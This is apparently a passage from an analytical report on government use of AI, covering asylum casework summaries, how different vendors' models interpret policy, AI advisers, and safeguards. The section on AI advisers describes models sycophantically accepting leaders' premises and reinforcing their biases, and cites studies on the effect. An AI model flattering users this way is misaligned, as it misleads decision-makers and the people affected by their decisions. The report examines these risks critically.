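The 15 percent comes from a second review of 56 summaries that had failed or been flagged, 30 of which failed again. Both live figures are higher than the pilot's, and the Open Rights Group calls them significantly higher, but the pilot and live checks measured different things. The live check was more lenient about omissions and may have been stricter about usefulness, so the figures don't show whether the summaries got worse. They also don't show how many asylum decisions were wrong, because a caseworker who read the transcript could have noticed a problem with the summary.

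The Open Rights Group also objects that specialists checked only about 0.3 percent of the summaries. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced, so this estimate assumes one for each of roughly 70,000 cases. Checking a small fraction does not in itself make the failure rate unreliable. If the specialists picked summaries at random, a sample of 203 is enough to put the first-review failure rate between about 17 and 28 percent.

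The check cannot protect individual claimants. If 22 percent of the 70,000 summaries would have failed it, the specialists found 45 of about 15,500 failures, and caseworkers would have to catch the rest.

### The same policy through different vendors' models

An agency also has to choose whose model to use. *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) compares how ChatGPT, Claude and Grok interpreted the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a Biden administration rule about which countries could have access to the most powerful American AI systems.

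ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all described the policy as a national security document when Carvão and colleagues asked what it was about. The researchers then gave each model a detailed checklist like one a policy analyst would use. ChatGPT and Claude identified the policy's cybersecurity safeguards, compliance requirements and audits. Grok still treated it mainly as a document about export controls and missed the safety and oversight provisions.

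The example comes from a larger study in which models scored how far each policy dealt with antitrust, economic resilience, human and civil rights, national security, and safety and security. The study used 91 model policies and then 883 other documents about AI governance. Grok typically put more than 70 percent of its weight on one of these dimensions, and more than 80 percent over a third of the time. ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely to identify several goals in a policy. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Kimi, behaved more like Grok and often scored a dimension at exactly zero.

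These are scores on a checklist, so they are only indirect evidence about the summaries the models would write unprompted. The three models agreed on the open question, which is closer to an ordinary request for a summary. A concentrated score is not necessarily an error, since an export rule may be mostly about national security. A model that finds five goals in every document would be no more useful than one that always finds a single goal. Missing the audit requirements altogether is harder to defend, because they are in the text.

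Carvão and colleagues argue that the pattern is too consistent across both sets of documents to be a result of sensitivity to the prompt or random variation. They seem right about random variation, since the same model would hardly come out ahead hundreds of times by chance. Their claim about the prompt is doubtful, because every model received the same prompt structure, and a different one might have narrowed the gap. They also say that they cannot identify the cause, which could be the training data, the product's hidden instructions or something else, and that an update could change the pattern.

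An agency's briefings could change when it switches vendors or a vendor updates a model, even though the policies have not changed. If the briefings stopped mentioning audit requirements, for example, officials might assume that those requirements no longer mattered. Carvão and colleagues recommend that agencies record which model and version they used, how they prompted it and how they validated it. This record would not prevent such changes, but it would help explain them later.

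### Whether AI advisers would repeat leaders' assumptions

A caseworker or policy analyst usually has a standard question to answer, while a head of government can ask anything, in any words. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, warns that AI could amplify leaders' biases, "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis".

A president who believes that a rival is bluffing might ask a model how to respond to the bluff. If the model accepts the premise, its advice will depend on the rival not being serious. The president may then treat the advice as a second opinion that supports the original belief, and so count the same belief twice. Some readers of the Iraq briefings could have made the same mistake.

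Some evidence supports each step. Leading questions lowered the accuracy of the models that Kim and colleagues tested on legal, medical and financial cases. A Princeton paper described by Defense One (2026) found that sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, gives people false confidence and isolates them within their existing biases. But these studies did not involve presidents, who also hear from rival departments and from officials with their own sources.

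Human advisers flatter leaders too, so the relevant comparison is between a model and an eager aide. Leaders know that an aide has a career to protect and can discount the aide's agreement. A model seems to have no stake in the answer, which may make its agreement more persuasive than it should be.

The case for AI advisers is that a model can read far more than a hurried official and give the last file the same attention as the first. Direct evidence for this is thin. Fortune (2024) describes Sable Spear, a 2019 operation in which the contractor Rhombus Power used generative AI to summarize evidence for potential criminal cases. Brian Drake, then the Defense Intelligence Agency's director of AI, said the work would have been impossible without AI. The company also predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead with 80 percent certainty. That is impressive if Rhombus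 rarely makes such predictions, but one correct forecast is weak evidence without a record of the others.

A stronger argument is how badly people can perform under pressure. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of asylum casework*, reports what the British borders inspectorate found at the Home Office in the second half of 2025:

- By the inspectors' calculation, 54 percent of asylum decisions reached the two highest quality grades over a year, against a target of 75 percent. The Home Office put the figure at 62 percent.
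- In a small internal review of decisions to grant asylum, 37 of 47 did not contain enough evidence to support a decision.
- About 84 percent of the decision-makers who answered a survey thought that senior managers put quantity before quality.
- Decision-makers were leaving at a rate of 42 percent a year, typically after about 11 months in the job.

Inspectors also found cases in which caseworkers had recorded or assessed the relevant facts poorly. It is unclear whether a summary tool with a failure rate of 15 or 22 percent is worse than a rushed reading, because that rate applies to summaries, while the inspectors assessed whole decisions. No one has had careful readers judge both on the same files.

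The same findings are also a reason not to rely on people to catch the model's mistakes. Caseworkers with the least time to read a transcript would benefit most from a summary, but they are also the least likely to check it.

"More evenly" also needs some qualification. One model may apply the same standard to every file, which is fairer than letting the outcome depend on which caseworker a claimant gets. But any flaw in that standard affects every file, whereas several hundred caseworkers make different mistakes. The results from Carvão and colleagues also suggest that the standard would depend on the vendor.

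Both sides could be right about different tasks. A leader's opinions are unlikely to affect a model's answers when it works through thousands of files with a fixed set of questions, but they can easily affect what it says in a private conversation with the leader, however much the model has read.

### Safeguards and whether they work

Governments have adopted several safeguards for model-written reports but apply them unevenly. The Pentagon's principles require military AI to be traceable, reliable and governable, and require people to exercise appropriate judgment over its use. But Schuler, citing CNN, writes that parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different systems and safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying AI output.

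Links to sources are the simplest safeguard. The pilot version of the Home Office's summaries had no references to the transcript because its designers wanted to keep it technically simple, and some caseworkers said that the summaries saved them little time as a result. The policy search tool does give references, and its users said that it provided sufficient information and references for 82 percent of queries. This shows that people like having references, but not how often they follow them or whether those who do make better decisions.

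The Home Office relies mainly on human review. Norris (2026) explains in *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, that the summary tool follows the "human in the loop" principle, under which it assists caseworkers but cannot decide a claim. A monthly check looks at whether caseworkers have read all the evidence, but according to Illingworth it doesn't cover the summaries.

Illingworth argues that the claim that caseworkers still read everything contradicts the claim that the tool saves 23 minutes. That time was spent reviewing transcripts, so the tool can save it only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. This argument is slightly overstated, because people often read a long document faster once they know what it is about, and caseworkers in the pilot described the summary as a refresher that oriented them. But a third is a large saving for orientation alone,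 and the Home Office has published nothing showing how much of it came from reading faster and how much from reading less.

It is also unclear whether the saving has sped up the system. The Open Rights Group calculated that average monthly asylum decisions fell by about 42 percent after April 2026 compared with the same period in 2025, while the average wait between interview and decision rose by 29 percent. Staffing and priorities could account for these changes, so they aren't evidence that the summaries slowed the work.

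The Home Office investigated over-reliance by asking caseworkers about it in 11 interviews after the summary pilot. None of the caseworkers thought the summaries had influenced their decisions or could do so. This is weak evidence, because people are poor judges of such influence. Readers of product reviews, for example, underestimated how often an AI summary had swayed them more than the reviews had.

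Research on other users suggests the opposite. Defense One reports that researchers at Wharton, a business school, found people spending less and less time checking a language model's results or using their own judgment. Some relied on its answer even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". The effect may be smaller among the Home Office's asylum caseworkers, who have training and a duty to read the file.

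A second human check may not help much if it is also unreliable. At the Home Office, technical specialists assess the quality of decisions, and senior caseworkers then assess their work. Tuckett reports that only 38 percent of these second-level assessments were satisfactory in the year to October 2025, and that some units were not carrying them out.

Caseworkers can also report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. The specialists' sample suggests there were thousands of poor summaries in that time. Caseworkers may have overlooked the faults, noticed them and not bothered to report them, or thought them too minor to matter. A more informative test would put known errors and omissions into summaries of closed cases and count how many the caseworkers found. That would measure over-reliance directly without putting claimants at risk.

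The policy search tool has even less oversight. Anna Turley, the minister then responsible, confirmed in August 2026 that the Home Office had stopped testing it.

Outside scrutiny has been limited. The Home Office has no plans for an independent audit. It has not listed either tool on the government's public register of algorithms, though it says it is completing the records retrospectively. The inspectorate may examine the tools next year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). A Home Office spokesperson responded that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the department regularly monitors how the tools perform.

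Disclosure to claimants could work as a check, because they know what happened in the interview and are better placed than anyone to spot a missing fact. Claimants can correct the interview record, but Illingworth notes that they cannot see the summary, and Turley has confirmed that officials do not specifically tell them about the use of AI. Lawyers commissioned by the Open Rights Group argued in March 2026 that denying claimants the chance to correct an inaccurate summary could breach data protection law. The Electronic Immigration Network quotes their reasoning that the tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" and do not just index existing text.

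No court has ruled on that argument. Letting claimants review the summaries would also take time and often require a translator, which could use up much of the 23 minutes the tool is supposed to save.
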